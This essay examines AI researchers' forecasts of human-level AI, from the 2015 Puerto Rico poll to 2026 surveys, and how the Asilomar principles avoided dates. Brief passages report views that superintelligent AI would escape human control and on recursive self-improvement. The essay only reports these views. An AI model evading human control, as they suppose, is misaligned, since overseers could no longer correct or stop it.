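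The surveys also combine answers in different ways. FLI reported a median, whereas Grace and colleagues averaged everyone's probabilities for each year and reported the year in which the average reached 50%. Suppose three researchers give human-level AI a 75%, a 50% and a 0% chance by 2045. The median 50% year is 2045, but the average probability by then is only 42%. If the first two probabilities rise to 85% and 65% by 2060 and the third stays at zero, the average doesn't reach 50% until 2060. The Puerto Rico group included people who guessed hundreds of years, so averaging the group's probabilities might also have given a date later than 2045.

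Agreement with other surveys can't make up for FLI's missing documentation. The median that Tegmark reports, 2055, is 15 years from Müller and Bostrom's result but only six from Grace and colleagues'. Until someone establishes which median is right for the poll, nobody can tell which surveys it agrees with.

The matching surveys are also not independent. Bostrom helped run both and then spoke in Puerto Rico, and Müller and Bostrom report a significant overlap between the people polled in 2011 and those at a 2009 conference on AGI. They also say that predictions about AI tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so", regardless of when people are asked. If many people answer from habit, polls from 2012 and 2015 will give similar years even if neither group knows anything about the actual date.

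Forecasts also depend on how a poll defines the milestone. The 21 respondents at the 2009 conference gave a 50% chance of a machine passing a school exam for nine-year-olds by 2030, passing the Turing test by 2040 and doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. The Puerto Rico poll gave no definition, so a researcher answering it could have had any of these in mind.

### The shift between 2022 and 2023

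The forecasts of AI researchers in general have since moved to about the date that FLI published. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues sent their survey to people who had published at six leading AI venues, and offered each $50. They received 2,778 responses, from 15% of the working addresses. The forecast for machines that can do every task had moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060. In the 2023 survey, which followed the release of ChatGPT, it was 2047. The forecast for the automation of all jobs fell from 2164 to 2116 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

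An influx of enthusiasts is unlikely to explain the change. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought a great deal about when such machines would arrive, while about a third of those who filled in the form at the 2011 conference called such issues a major focus of their research. Grace and colleagues found that people in industry and highly cited authors were less likely to respond in 2023, but most of the traits they checked, including citations, had no significant link with the dates people gave.

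About eight years earlier, the Puerto Rico researchers had named a year within two years of 2047. That is to their credit if the field had good reasons for changing its forecast, but 2047 is only another forecast. Researchers' earlier answers also give little reason to treat it as precise. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that researchers in 2022 did not expect AI to be able to write simple Python code until around 2027, though AI could do it by 2024 at the latest.

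Opinion about the takeoff changed much less. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that AI would be vastly better than humans in all professions within two years of the every-task milestone, and within 30 years. The median answers were 10% and 50% in 2016, and 10% and 60% in 2023. If the chance rises in a straight line between the two 2023 answers, it reaches 50% after about 24 years. Most AI researchers therefore still expected a much slower takeoff than Bostrom and Musk described at Asilomar, even after their forecast for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier.

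### Expert forecasts in 2026

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved towards earlier dates, and that the markets and models now centred on the 2030s. They think different definitions explain much, but not all, of the remaining disagreement. People with similar training, in the same organization and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

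The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026, using a demanding definition of AGI. It had to be a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It also had to cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The experts' median was 2050, while superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, gave 2047. Both dates apply only if most of the panel comes to agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If Kurzweil is right that people will argue for years about whether a machine counts as AGI, the machine could exist well before most of the panel agrees that it is AGI.

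The panel's experts also predicted the longest software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours. The evaluation group METR reported a model at 3.1 hours while the survey was still open, more than seven months before the deadline.

A poll from February 2026 resembles FLI's more closely. The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for leading figures in work on threats to human survival. Its organizers surveyed the guests beforehand and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to this. They defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people can, whether or not employers adopt it. The median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and the middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036. The latest answer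 was 2045, which was the median in the Puerto Rico poll.

The summit's date is 17 years earlier than the panel's, and their different definitions don't easily explain the gap. The summit's definition includes physical jobs, which several respondents said made their dates later. But it also leaves out up to a tenth of all roles, while the panel's allows no exceptions among non-physical occupations, and that would tend to make the summit's date earlier.

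When the organizers published the results, one critic objected that they had chosen the guests partly for sharing a particular set of ideas. He said that organizers invite like-minded people, give them essays by central members of the group, poll them, and then report that leaders in the field agree. He estimated that the guests represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety. He was objecting mainly to the answers on which risks deserve more money, but another reader applied the point to the forecast dates, since people who think AGI is very far away are less likely to make AI safety their career, and so few of them would be invited.

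One of the organizers agreed that they had selected guests for shared beliefs and thought this was fair for an event about existential risk. He was less convinced that the essays had changed the results, since many guests had probably answered before reading them and had thought about these questions for years. His reply about the essays is reasonable, but it doesn't resolve the problem of how guests were selected. FLI's choice of guests raises the same problem, though its group was more varied. Some of the researchers in Puerto Rico guessed hundreds of years, while nobody who answered at the summit guessed more than 19 years.

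An unrepresentative group can still be right, and people who have studied a subject for years may know more about it than a random sample of authors. One way to test this is to compare predictions that have already come due. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted AI's progress during 2025 about as well as other respondents did.

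## The Asilomar principles and their lack of dates

The 23 principles approved by vote at Asilomar in January 2017 contain no dates, although some of the guests who voted had already published dates for human-level AI or run surveys that asked for them. The only time horizon is in the preamble, where the Future of Life Institute (FLI) writes that AI developed under these principles will help people "in the decades and centuries ahead". That phrase refers to the benefits of AI in general, and it is consistent with expecting superintelligence in 2030 or not expecting it at all.

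### From a long list to 23 principles

According to the Future of Life Institute, the organizers first read reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiled a long list of views on how people should manage the technology. They then looked for overlaps and simplified the list into a first set of principles. The philosopher Patrick Lin told Conn that he valued this step because, in his view, the institute had consolidated earlier proposals from Stanford, the White House and the engineers' association IEEE instead of just adding another.

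The organizers then surveyed the attendees, collected their suggestions and took a heavily revised list to Asilomar, where small groups discussed it. The groups wrote several new principles, improved others and produced competing versions of some. Bart Selman, one of the nine superintelligence panelists, recalled in *Bart Selman Interview* (Conn, 2017) that most of the principles sounded obviously good in the lunchtime discussions and that people modified a few. Scott Alexander of Slate Star Codex joined one of these discussions.

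In the last step, FLI surveyed all attendees about every version of every principle. The final list has 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants. Gizmodo reports that the organizers chose this threshold to set a high bar, and that the discussions were often contentious. If all 156 people on FLI's list of attendees voted, any 16 of them could block a principle.

Each principle had 90% support, but the share of attendees who supported the whole list could have been much lower. If a different tenth of the voters had withheld support from each of the five principles on longer-term issues, only half would have supported all five. With ten such principles, nobody would have supported all ten. The real overlap among supporters was probably much larger, because people who object to one principle often object to similar ones, but FLI's account doesn't include vote counts.

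The account also omits the drafts and the rejected versions. The final text has no date, but neither FLI nor the signatories it interviewed mention a proposal for a dated principle, so there is no basis for saying that the attendees rejected one.

### What 90% of a divided group can accept

A hypothetical example shows how hard it would have been for a date to pass. Suppose that, of 100 attendees, 35 expect human-level AI before 2040, 35 expect it between 2040 and 2070, 20 expect it later and 10 think it will never come. Suppose also that each person votes only for statements that match their own expectation.

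| Statement | Votes out of 100 | Reaches 90%? |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI will come before 2040 | 35 | No |
| Human-level AI will not come before 2040 | 65 | No |
| Human-level AI will come by 2070 | 70 | No |
| Human-level AI will come eventually | 90 | Only just |
| People should avoid strong assumptions about the limits of AI | 90 to 100 | Yes |

No date up to 2070 would get more than 70 votes. Even "eventually" would fail if one more person answered "never". The call to avoid strong assumptions would pass even if all ten people who answered "never" voted against it. Some of them would probably vote for it, since a person can doubt that human-level AI will come without being certain that it won't.

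Real groups have been similarly divided. Only about three quarters of the conference guests Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed in 2011 would have agreed with a principle that human-level AI had at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2080.

Comparing competing versions also favoured modest wording. Anyone who believes that advanced AI will transform life on Earth must also believe that it could, but the reverse is not true. If people vote consistently, "could" therefore gets at least as many votes as "will", and a group that needs 90% agreement will tend to choose the weaker claim.

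However, the threshold alone can't explain the absence of dates, because some dated statements could have passed. In the example, the 70 people who expected human-level AI by 2070 and most of those who expected it later would probably have accepted "There is at least a 5% chance of human-level AI by 2070." A dated plan, such as funding safety research at a certain level until 2030, would not have required agreement on a forecast.

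A simpler reason may be that FLI was not collecting forecasts. Its starting list contained views on how people should manage AI, and such a list leads to statements about conduct. The organizers also had no date of their own to promote. They wrote in a post about the drafting, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), that a major change was coming "over unknown timescales".

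The choice of guests also affected what could get onto the list. The AI researcher Bill Hibbard attended the Puerto Rico conference, but FLI did not invite him to Asilomar. He explained in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (2017) that he refused to sign because the list had no general principle on making the purpose and methods of advanced AI public. He thought he or either of two like-minded colleagues could have argued for one if FLI had invited them. Three more votes would hardly have changed a survey of about 150 people, but one person in a small group can propose a new principle. The list could therefore lack a principle with a date because nobody there suggested one.

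### The wording of principles 19 to 23

The last five principles come under the heading "Longer-term Issues".

| Principle | What a signatory accepts | Words that leave the timing or likelihood open |
|---|---|---|
| 19, Capability Caution | No strong assumptions about upper limits on future AI | "There being no consensus" |
| 20, Importance | Planning, care and resources for advanced AI | "could represent a profound change"; "commensurate" |
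| 21, Risks | Planning and mitigation, especially for catastrophic or existential risks | "commensurate with their expected impact" |
| 22, Recursive Self-Improvement | Strict safety and control measures for AI designed to improve or copy itself | "could lead to rapidly increasing quality or quantity" |
| 23, Common Good | Superintelligence only for widely shared ethical ideals and the benefit of all humanity | "should only be developed" |

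Principle 19 is about how capable AI might become, not how soon. Two people can agree that nobody should assume a ceiling at the human level, even if one expects AI to pass that level in 2035 and the other in 2400. Some supporters also read the principle more strongly than its wording justifies. Conn (2017), in *How Smart Can AI Get?*, interpreted it to mean that, without concrete evidence, "it's safer to assume that there are no upper limits". But people can avoid assuming a limit without assuming that there is none.

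The word "could" in principle 20 makes the claim true even if the chance of a profound change is small. The drafters also left "advanced AI" undefined. *Preparing for the Biggest Change in Human History* (Conn, 2017) shows that people with quite different views accepted this wording. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, said that the design of human-level AI would be the most impactful event in human history and that nobody could over-prepare for it. Guruduth Banavar of IBM said that he strongly believed the principle too, but he was thinking of AI that works with people, and considered autonomous AI "too far out". The two would probably not have agreed on a date for autonomous AI.

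Toby Walsh, a computer scientist who had run his own survey of AI forecasts, told Conn that principle 20 would apply to any technology that changes society, such as the steam engine, the internet or fire. He thought people had not planned well for the internet and social media. If he is right, a person can accept the principle without holding any view about superintelligence.

Principle 22 requires safety measures as soon as someone designs an AI system to improve or copy itself in a way that could make it rapidly better or more numerous, whatever the date. People who expect a takeoff of days and people who expect one of decades can both accept this, since the principle doesn't put a number on "rapidly". The requirement still applies if such a system comes earlier than expected. But the principle doesn't specify when the measures have to be ready, and a developer who starts to design them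 only when such a system exists may be too late.

Principle 23 is the only one that contains the word "superintelligence". Its phrase "should only be developed" limits the purposes for which people may develop superintelligence, but does not predict that they will.

*Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), a critical article on the conference, concluded that the principles rest on the assumption that AI will develop superintelligence. The wording doesn't support so strong a claim, because every sentence about advanced AI or superintelligence is either conditional or a rule of conduct. The criticism is better founded as a point about emphasis. Five of the 23 principles cover longer-term issues, but none of the 23 addresses whether anyone should build superintelligence at all. A reader could easily conclude that superintelligence is certain to arrive and that only how it arrives is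 undecided.

The lack of dates has helped the text to last. The State of California's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), a resolution proposed six years after the conference, reproduces all 23 principles and expresses the legislature's support for them. It adds that AI is poised to disrupt fields such as healthcare, law and finance "in the coming decades", but does not mention when superintelligence might come. If the principles had included a typical forecast from 2017, it would already have looked out of date, because AI researchers' median forecasts moved earlier by more than a decade after the release of ChatGPT.

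### Agreement on possibility without consensus on limits

Apart from Musk's joke, the nine panelists agreed on stage that superintelligence was possible, and most said that it would happen. Principle 19, which the attendees approved at the same conference, cites a lack of consensus about the upper limits of AI capabilities. These positions are compatible, mainly because one concerns whether machines can surpass humans and the other concerns how far they can go. A person who thinks that the limit of machine intelligence is well above the human level may still have no idea where it is. Two panelists could also both answer "yes" even if one expected machines to level off at the ability of a large team of excellent scientists and the other saw no practical limit.

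Selman supported both statements. He explained to Conn that opinions differed widely about when superhuman AI would emerge and whether it would cover all abilities or only some. Although he had answered "yes" on the panel, he thought it wrong to assume either that people will reach superhuman AI or that some limit will stop them. He had seen exciting progress in AI stall several times, so he was not certain that the advances of the previous two or three years would continue, but he thought nobody should assume that they would end.

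Only nine of the 156 people on FLI's list were panelists, too few to decide a vote that needed 141 supporters. The audience included public sceptics of superintelligence, who could accept principle 19 because it doesn't commit anyone to the panel's view.

### Weld's objection and the worst case

In the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview*, Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, said he agreed with principle 19 because, as a scientist, he opposed strong or unjustified assumptions about anything. But he thought the principle implied "an immediate danger" that AI would very soon become superhumanly and generally intelligent. He worried that this would distract people from more urgent problems, such as job losses and terrorists who use AI as a weapon.

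The wording of principle 19 doesn't imply "soon", but Weld had reason to read it that way. He said that "a number of people at the workshop" thought the danger was immediate. FLI cut this remark from the shorter versions of his answer in its post introducing the principles and in Conn's article on principle 19. The full interview is therefore better evidence of opinion at Asilomar than the principle, although Weld didn't say how many people he meant or how many years they had in mind.

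The principle is also one-sided, because it warns against underestimating AI and nothing else on the list warns against overestimating it. People usually warn others about mistakes they think likely, so the principle can leave readers expecting very capable AI even though it makes no forecast. Adding "or strong assumptions that AI will pass any particular level" would have answered much of Weld's objection and matched Selman's opinion that both assumptions are wrong.

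Like Selman and Russell, Weld expected machines to become superhuman in narrow areas first. He argued that the immediate danger depended less on a system's intelligence than on its autonomy and power to act. AlphaGo could not hurt anyone, but Knight Capital's much less intelligent trading system lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Weld still supported some research on general AI, and he signed the principles although their wording left him "a little bit torn".

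Yampolskiy defended principle 19 by arguing for planning for the worst case. He told Conn (2017), in *Roman Yampolskiy Interview*, that researchers in cryptography and complexity theory assume the worst by default, so people who work on AI safety should assume that AI will become "maximally capable". If they are wrong, he said, "we will still be in great shape". This reasoning works well in cryptography, because a cipher designed to resist an attacker who knows the whole method except the key will also resist attackers who know less.

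Yet cryptographers do assume upper limits. Most modern ciphers are secure only against attackers with limited computing power, since an attacker without that limit could try every key. A cipher's designer must decide how strong an attacker to plan for, but "maximally capable" doesn't specify how strong an AI to plan for. Yampolskiy doubted that preparation would work against the strongest systems. In the same interview, he said that intelligence and control are inversely related and that people would lose all control as superintelligent systems appeared.

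Worst-case planning also takes effort away from other problems, and Weld's objection is strongest on this point. A longer key takes a computer only a little extra time to process, but researchers who devote their careers to superintelligence can't devote them to unemployment or terrorism. Yampolskiy would clearly be right to prepare for everything if doing so took nothing from other work. Because it does, the choice depends on how likely the worst case is and how soon it could come. Someone who applied his method to timing would plan for the earliest plausible date, not the median, and would still need a forecast to find it.

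### The probability behind "commensurate"

The drafters of principle 21 wanted efforts to match the expected impact of each risk. In risk analysis, expected impact usually means

expected impact = probability × size of the damage

Lin pointed out to Conn that "commensurate" could refer to the probability, the damage or the product of the two, and that these readings can lead to different conclusions. His example was a risk to everyone in the world with a probability of 0.000001%, or one in 100 million. The table compares it with two invented risks, using a world population of 7.5 billion.

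| Risk | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent accidents | 100% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| A regional disaster | 1% | 10 million | 100,000 |
| Lin's risk to everyone | 0.000001% | 7.5 billion | 75 |

Ranking the risks by probability puts the frequent accidents first, ranking them by expected deaths puts the regional disaster first, and ranking them by damage alone puts Lin's risk first. A signatory could use any of these rankings and still claim to follow principle 21.

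Lin worried that very large numbers would "break the formula". They don't in the table, where his risk has the lowest expected death toll, but they would if the planner also counted people who would never be born after an extinction. With 10 quadrillion future people, the same tiny probability gives 100 million expected deaths, a thousand times as many as the regional disaster. Yampolskiy reached his conclusion this way, by multiplying even a small chance by the number of people it would affect. The result depends mostly on how many future people the planner counts, and very little on evidence about AI.

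Selman thought the probability of a catastrophe was certainly "not zero", and that part of the research community should therefore take it seriously. A nonzero probability is enough to justify some effort, but not to decide how much, because 0.000001% and 10% are both above zero. Anyone who applies principle 21 to superintelligence over the next 20 years has to estimate the chance that it will arrive in that time, a forecast the drafters left out of the text.

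Nate Soares, the executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to the formula. He told Conn (2017), in *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?*, that attention should be proportional to how useful it is, not to the size of the risk. Suppose a million dollars of research would reduce one risk, with an expected damage of 1,000 units, by 0.1%, and another, with an expected damage of 100 units, by 5%. The money would prevent one unit of damage in the first case and five in the second, so it should go to the smaller risk. This standard also depends on timing, since research may be less useful when the machine is a century away than when engineers already know its design.

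Soares also proposed a version of principle 21 with "more teeth". It said that mishandling the development of machines with human or greater abilities poses enormous risks of accidents worldwide, and that researchers should not feel pressure to cut corners on safety. He wanted a stronger principle and wasn't trying to win a 90% vote, yet his version has no date either. This supports the idea that people who write such texts mostly set out to describe conduct, and that compromise was not the only reason for leaving out dates.

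Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of FLI, did see a use for forecasts. He told Gizmodo that people should take AI as seriously as its capabilities warrant, and that "clear assessments and forecasts" without hype would be a good starting point. He added that no AI system of the time was going to "go rogue". On this view, forecasts belong in separate work that people can revise every year while the principles stay the same.

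### From the 2015 letter to the 2025 statement

FLI's earlier open letter, which followed the Puerto Rico conference and appeared in AI Magazine as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), also gives no dates for future advances in AI. It mentions neither human-level AI nor superintelligence. The signatories agreed that AI research was "progressing steadily", that its impact was likely to grow and that researchers should make increasingly capable systems robust and beneficial. The closest thing to a date is the word "today", which refers to when useful research could begin.

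This wording attracted people who disagreed sharply about the long term. The early signatories include Bostrom, Musk and Yudkowsky, who had warned about superintelligence, and LeCun and Etzioni, who thought such warnings exaggerated. Weld and Yampolskiy also signed. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time the magazine went to press. Their signatures are strong evidence that they supported safety research, but not evidence of when any of them expected superintelligence.

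In March 2023, FLI published another open letter, which called on laboratories to pause the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Blue and Hogan note that it quotes principle 20. The letter said that the necessary planning was not happening. It used an undated principle to support a demand with a definite start and a minimum length, but the six months were not a forecast of when anything would arrive.

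FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025), went much further. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably.

The call in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* has no date, but according to the paragraph of context above it, many leading AI companies have the stated goal of building superintelligence "in the coming decade". Counted from October 2025, that means by 2035, ten years before the median year for human-level AI in FLI's Puerto Rico poll.

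| FLI text | Superintelligence | Time reference |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2015 | Absent | Research can start "today" |
| Asilomar principles, 2017 | Named in principle 23 | Benefits "in the decades and centuries ahead" |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | The subject of the call | Companies aim for it "in the coming decade" |

The 2025 horizon describes what companies want, so a signatory could accept it as accurate and still expect the companies to fail. FLI went further in its press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which the institute's website now dates to March 2026. The release states, without citing a survey, that "leading AI experts" believe superintelligence is less than ten years away. Some prominent researchers held this view, but most experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey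 expected even AGI to take more than ten years.

The definitions also differ. The statement's context paragraph defines superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the press release defines it as AI that outperforms all humans on "most" of them. In the release, Bengio described a still lower threshold, saying that AI could surpass "most individuals" across most cognitive tasks within a few years. AI could reach that threshold years before anyone built the superintelligence that the statement would prohibit.

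The greater urgency also changed what FLI asked for. Principle 23 allows a developer with the right purpose to build superintelligence, while the 2025 statement would prohibit building it for any purpose until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, said in the press release that it was not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense, only a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

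In 2017 the lack of consensus was a reason not to assume a limit on what AI could do, but by 2025 FLI and its co-signatories wanted development prohibited for as long as consensus was lacking. They set no threshold for "broad" agreement. If the threshold were the 90% that FLI required at Asilomar, just over 10% of scientists could keep the prohibition in force in 2035 or later.

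## What attendees and outside observers reported

At least 90% of the voters at Asilomar supported each principle, and nearly everyone on the superintelligence panel expected superintelligence to come. But most of the 156 people on FLI's list were not on that panel. A few of them later described the meeting in blogs and interviews, reporting that attendees largely agreed that AI safety was worth studying but disagreed about how urgent it was.

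### Breaking the taboo

Scott Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that the 2017 conference was partly a "coming-out party" for AI safety research. Guests warmly received a talk that urged researchers to stop treating the field as taboo. The speaker mentioned a postdoctoral researcher who hid his interest in AI safety from his professor and later learned that the professor was secretly working on it too.

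Alexander thought the programme made it easier for cautious people to come. Superintelligence took up one afternoon among sessions on subjects such as jobs and weapons, so guests could tell their friends they were going for the other topics. Prominent researchers who publicly doubted superintelligence attended, and they heard respected colleagues applauded for calling for an end to the taboo.

He concluded that the meeting had created common knowledge that everyone valued research on AI's goals, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". Something is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The postdoc and his professor had both kept quiet about their interest because neither knew the other shared it. Public applause solves that problem, but it can also lead a sceptic to assume that everyone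 else is convinced and keep his doubts to himself. The applause was for safety research, so even someone who expected superintelligence in 2200 could join in.

To Alexander, most of the economists at Asilomar seemed convinced that technology was already causing unemployment. A friend reminded him that economists who go to AI conferences may not be typical, so he looked up a standing panel of economic experts and found that its members were uncertain but leaned the same way. For human-level AI, the nearest equivalent to that panel is the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues. The published researchers in that survey differed from the conference attendees, giving a date 16 years later than FLI's median for Puerto Rico.

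### The lunch tables

Alexander considered most of the draft principles "generic platitudes". He compared the debate over them to sensory deprivation, in which people with too little to perceive start to hallucinate. At his own table, a philosophy professor explained the moral idea behind each draft principle and led the group to an answer that seemed obviously correct in hindsight. Friends at other tables told him that reactions ranged from eye-rolling to deep emotional investment. According to his girlfriend, some tables "did everything short of come to blows".

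Selman, by contrast, remembered people accepting most of the principles at once. Both accounts can be true, since each person sat at only one table. Joshua Greene, a philosopher and psychologist who studies moral judgment, told Conn (2017) in *Joshua Greene Interview* that the difficulty was making the principles general enough for people to agree on, yet specific enough not to be empty. One guest may read a sentence as a platitude while another reads it as a commitment he could later be held to.

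Alexander didn't report what the angrier groups argued about, partly because conference policy discouraged it. Their arguments show that some guests cared a great deal about the wording, but not that they disagreed about superintelligence.

Other guests kept their disagreement to themselves. Dan Weld told the Future of Life Institute that he had wanted to bring up the problems of narrow superhuman systems but "never really found the right time". On the panel, Selman made a similar point about uneven progress, so the idea was not unwelcome. Anyone watching the audience could have mistaken Weld's silence for agreement with the emphasis on general intelligence.

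Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent signatories of the Asilomar principles, signed because he wanted to send a message, though he did not agree with all the wording. In *Yoshua Bengio Interview* (Conn, 2017), he objected to the principle that AI systems should be designed so that their goals can be assured to match human values. He thought "assured" was too strong and would have preferred something like "we'll do our best". He also agreed that he had not thought about AI safety as much before the conference, and said that he had not really known the people who worked on it.

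FLI had wanted to find out whether the AI community had a shared vision. Patrick Lin told Conn that "there is no AI community", only a loose group of programmers, roboticists, data scientists and others who lack the common training or licensing that lawyers and architects have. If he is right, it may be unclear whom an agreement among prominent attendees represents.

Accounts like these are good evidence of mood but poor evidence of how many people held each view. Selman could compare the mood at the two conferences because he had attended both, and he told Conn that he saw much more agreement about the importance of safety in 2017. But if one guest in ten thought superintelligence impossible, and guests sat at random at tables of ten, about 35% of the tables (0.9^10) would have had nobody with that view. An honest guest at one of those tables could have reported that everyone took the idea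 seriously.

Counting is even harder because the accounts don't name people, so a reader can't tell whether two accounts describe different people. The people who Weld said expected superhuman AI very soon may have been much of the audience or just a few of the speakers.

### What attendees told Popular Science in 2015

FLI kept the press out of the Puerto Rico conference and later would not give Popular Science a full guest list. Journalists covering the open letter had to rely on its text and whichever researchers they could reach. *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (Popular Science, 2015) accused CNET and BBC News of not trying to reach any researchers. By its account, both presented a mild letter about research priorities as a call to protect humanity from machines and rein in AI research. Neither quoted anyone who had helped write the letter. The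 article also complained that, for context, such stories recycled old warnings from Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, who were not AI researchers.

The writer also had little evidence. malachiorion (2015) introduced the article on the technology site Slashdot in *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing AI*, and mentioned speaking to FLI and to one researcher who had contributed to the letter. The researcher was Selman, and FLI's representative was Viktoriya Krakovna, one of its founders.

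Selman said the mainstream AI community believed that systems would reach human-level intelligence "in 10 or 20 years", between 2025 and 2035, but he did not mean in all aspects of intelligence. Machines might reach that level in speech and vision while still missing social cues that a toddler understands. He thought it much less clear whether computers would become great programmers or mathematicians, and suspected there might be fundamental barriers. This fits FLI's median of 2045 for human-level AI as a whole. Quoting him only as far as "20 years" would have made a cautious forecast look bold. Progress has been uneven, as Selman expected, but programming and mathematics became two of the fields in which AI advanced fastest.

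Selman had doubts about an intelligence explosion because some problems get exponentially harder as they get larger. A machine that tests every combination of *n* yes-or-no choices has 2^*n* combinations to try. Since 2^10 is about 1,000, a computer 1,000 times faster can handle only ten more choices in the same time. Selman argued that more resources need not bring an explosive increase in ability, and he thought people who had worked in AI for 20 or 30 years understood this better than newcomers did. The argument is strongest for problems with no shortcut. Nobody can search every possible game of Go, but AlphaGo beat the best players because it had learned which moves were worth considering.

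Selman called superintelligence "not that big of a worry for us" and a research topic for "a few people". Krakovna was alarmed that reporters had focused on it, since FLI had wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible. The Popular Science writer stated that researchers who were extremely concerned about superintelligence were "in the extreme minority", but two interviews could not establish that. Musk announced his $10 million soon after publication, and the writer added a note admitting to underplaying FLI's interest in immediate action on superintelligence.

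Popular Science soon returned to the subject with *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015), for which the writer interviewed LeCun, Bengio and the two founders of Vicarious about superintelligence. The writer said they had been chosen for their work in machine learning, not their opinions, and concluded that AI researchers were not worried about superintelligence "sneaking up on them, now or in the future".

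Dileep George, one of the Vicarious founders, had told the guests in Puerto Rico that same month that researchers would probably solve the fundamental problems of human-level intelligence within ten to twenty years. The two statements are consistent, because a person who expects human-level AI fairly soon can still think that its makers will see it coming and that no sudden explosion will follow. However, a reader of the magazine could easily have concluded that none of these researchers expected human-level AI for a very long time.

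Alexander replied with a list of his own. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* names eminent researchers who had made strong statements about superintelligence or its dangers, including several guests from Puerto Rico:

- Sutton had said in his talk there that human-level AIs "will not be under our control". A book by the broadcaster Glenn Beck reported that he predicted an intelligence explosion near the middle of the century, a date missing from his slides.
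- Shane Legg of DeepMind had told an interviewer that AI would pass the human level in the mid-2020s, though many people would not accept that it had happened. He expected things to get "really crazy" at some point between 2025 and 2040.
- Stuart Russell had found that some senior researchers who had never shown concern in public privately thought the field should take the issue very seriously.

Legg's dates are especially useful because his Asilomar talk is missing from the published record. Alexander chose people because they held such views, so his list shows that some leading researchers held them, but not that the views were common. Alexander also doubted that there were two opposing camps. He thought the people most worried about AI agreed with the two points that sceptics in the press kept making, that human-level AI was nowhere near and that banning AI research would be foolish.

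### What GiveWell's staff concluded

GiveWell, a charity evaluator then developing the Open Philanthropy Project, had been studying AI risk as a possible cause for donors. Its staff paused most of that work when they heard about the Puerto Rico conference, which they attended. Seven months later, GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) still called it "highly uncertain" when machines would be able to do most human jobs, but plausible that this would happen during the century. For nearer dates it cited Müller and Bostrom's survey, in which many researchers saw a substantial chance within 10 to 40 years.

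The staff were just as unsure about the speed of the takeoff. They pointed out that chess programs took decades to go from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone. If general intelligence developed the same way, people would have decades of warning between machines that rival capable humans and machines that outclass them all. The staff did not rely on this, because one game is weak evidence about a machine that can work on its own design. They favoured preparing for the risks because these were plausible and the stakes were extremely large, not because they expected superintelligence in a particular year.

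The staff also wanted to know why mainstream computer scientists paid the subject so little attention. They contacted senior researchers and used the conference to look for sophisticated arguments against preparing, but found the objections they heard largely unconvincing. They also couldn't tell how many signatories of FLI's open letter thought that losing control of advanced AI was a problem worth researching. They argued that there was reason for concern either way. If the signatories did think so, the problem deserved to be taken more seriously, and if they didn't, they had signed without engaging with the question, which suggested that the people best placed to examine the risk weren't doing so.

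Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher who helped organize the 2015 conference, gave some support to the second possibility. In Carnegie Council's *Control and Responsible Innovation of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a panel discussion, she recalled that AI researchers' first reaction was that "somebody else will think about this" while they got on with their theorems and experiments. But GiveWell's argument omits a third possibility, that a researcher may have considered the risk, judged it small or remote, and signed the letter for the rest of its contents. Selman helped write the letter, and his remarks to Popular Science fit this possibility much better than they fit a lack of engagement.

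### Who was missing from the room

Wendell Wallach, an ethicist who spoke alongside Rossi in 2018, described himself as one of the few guests in Puerto Rico who were not really part of the AI community. He told the Carnegie Council audience that many relevant fields were absent or "did not really have a voice" there, including machine ethics, the investigation of major accidents, and the study of how human operators work with complex machines. He used one of the grants funded by Musk to bring experts in such fields together with AI researchers in three workshops. Experts on accidents could have told the others how long it takes to make a new kind of machine safe, which matters to Russell's case for starting early, though they might not have changed anyone's forecast of when superintelligence would arrive.

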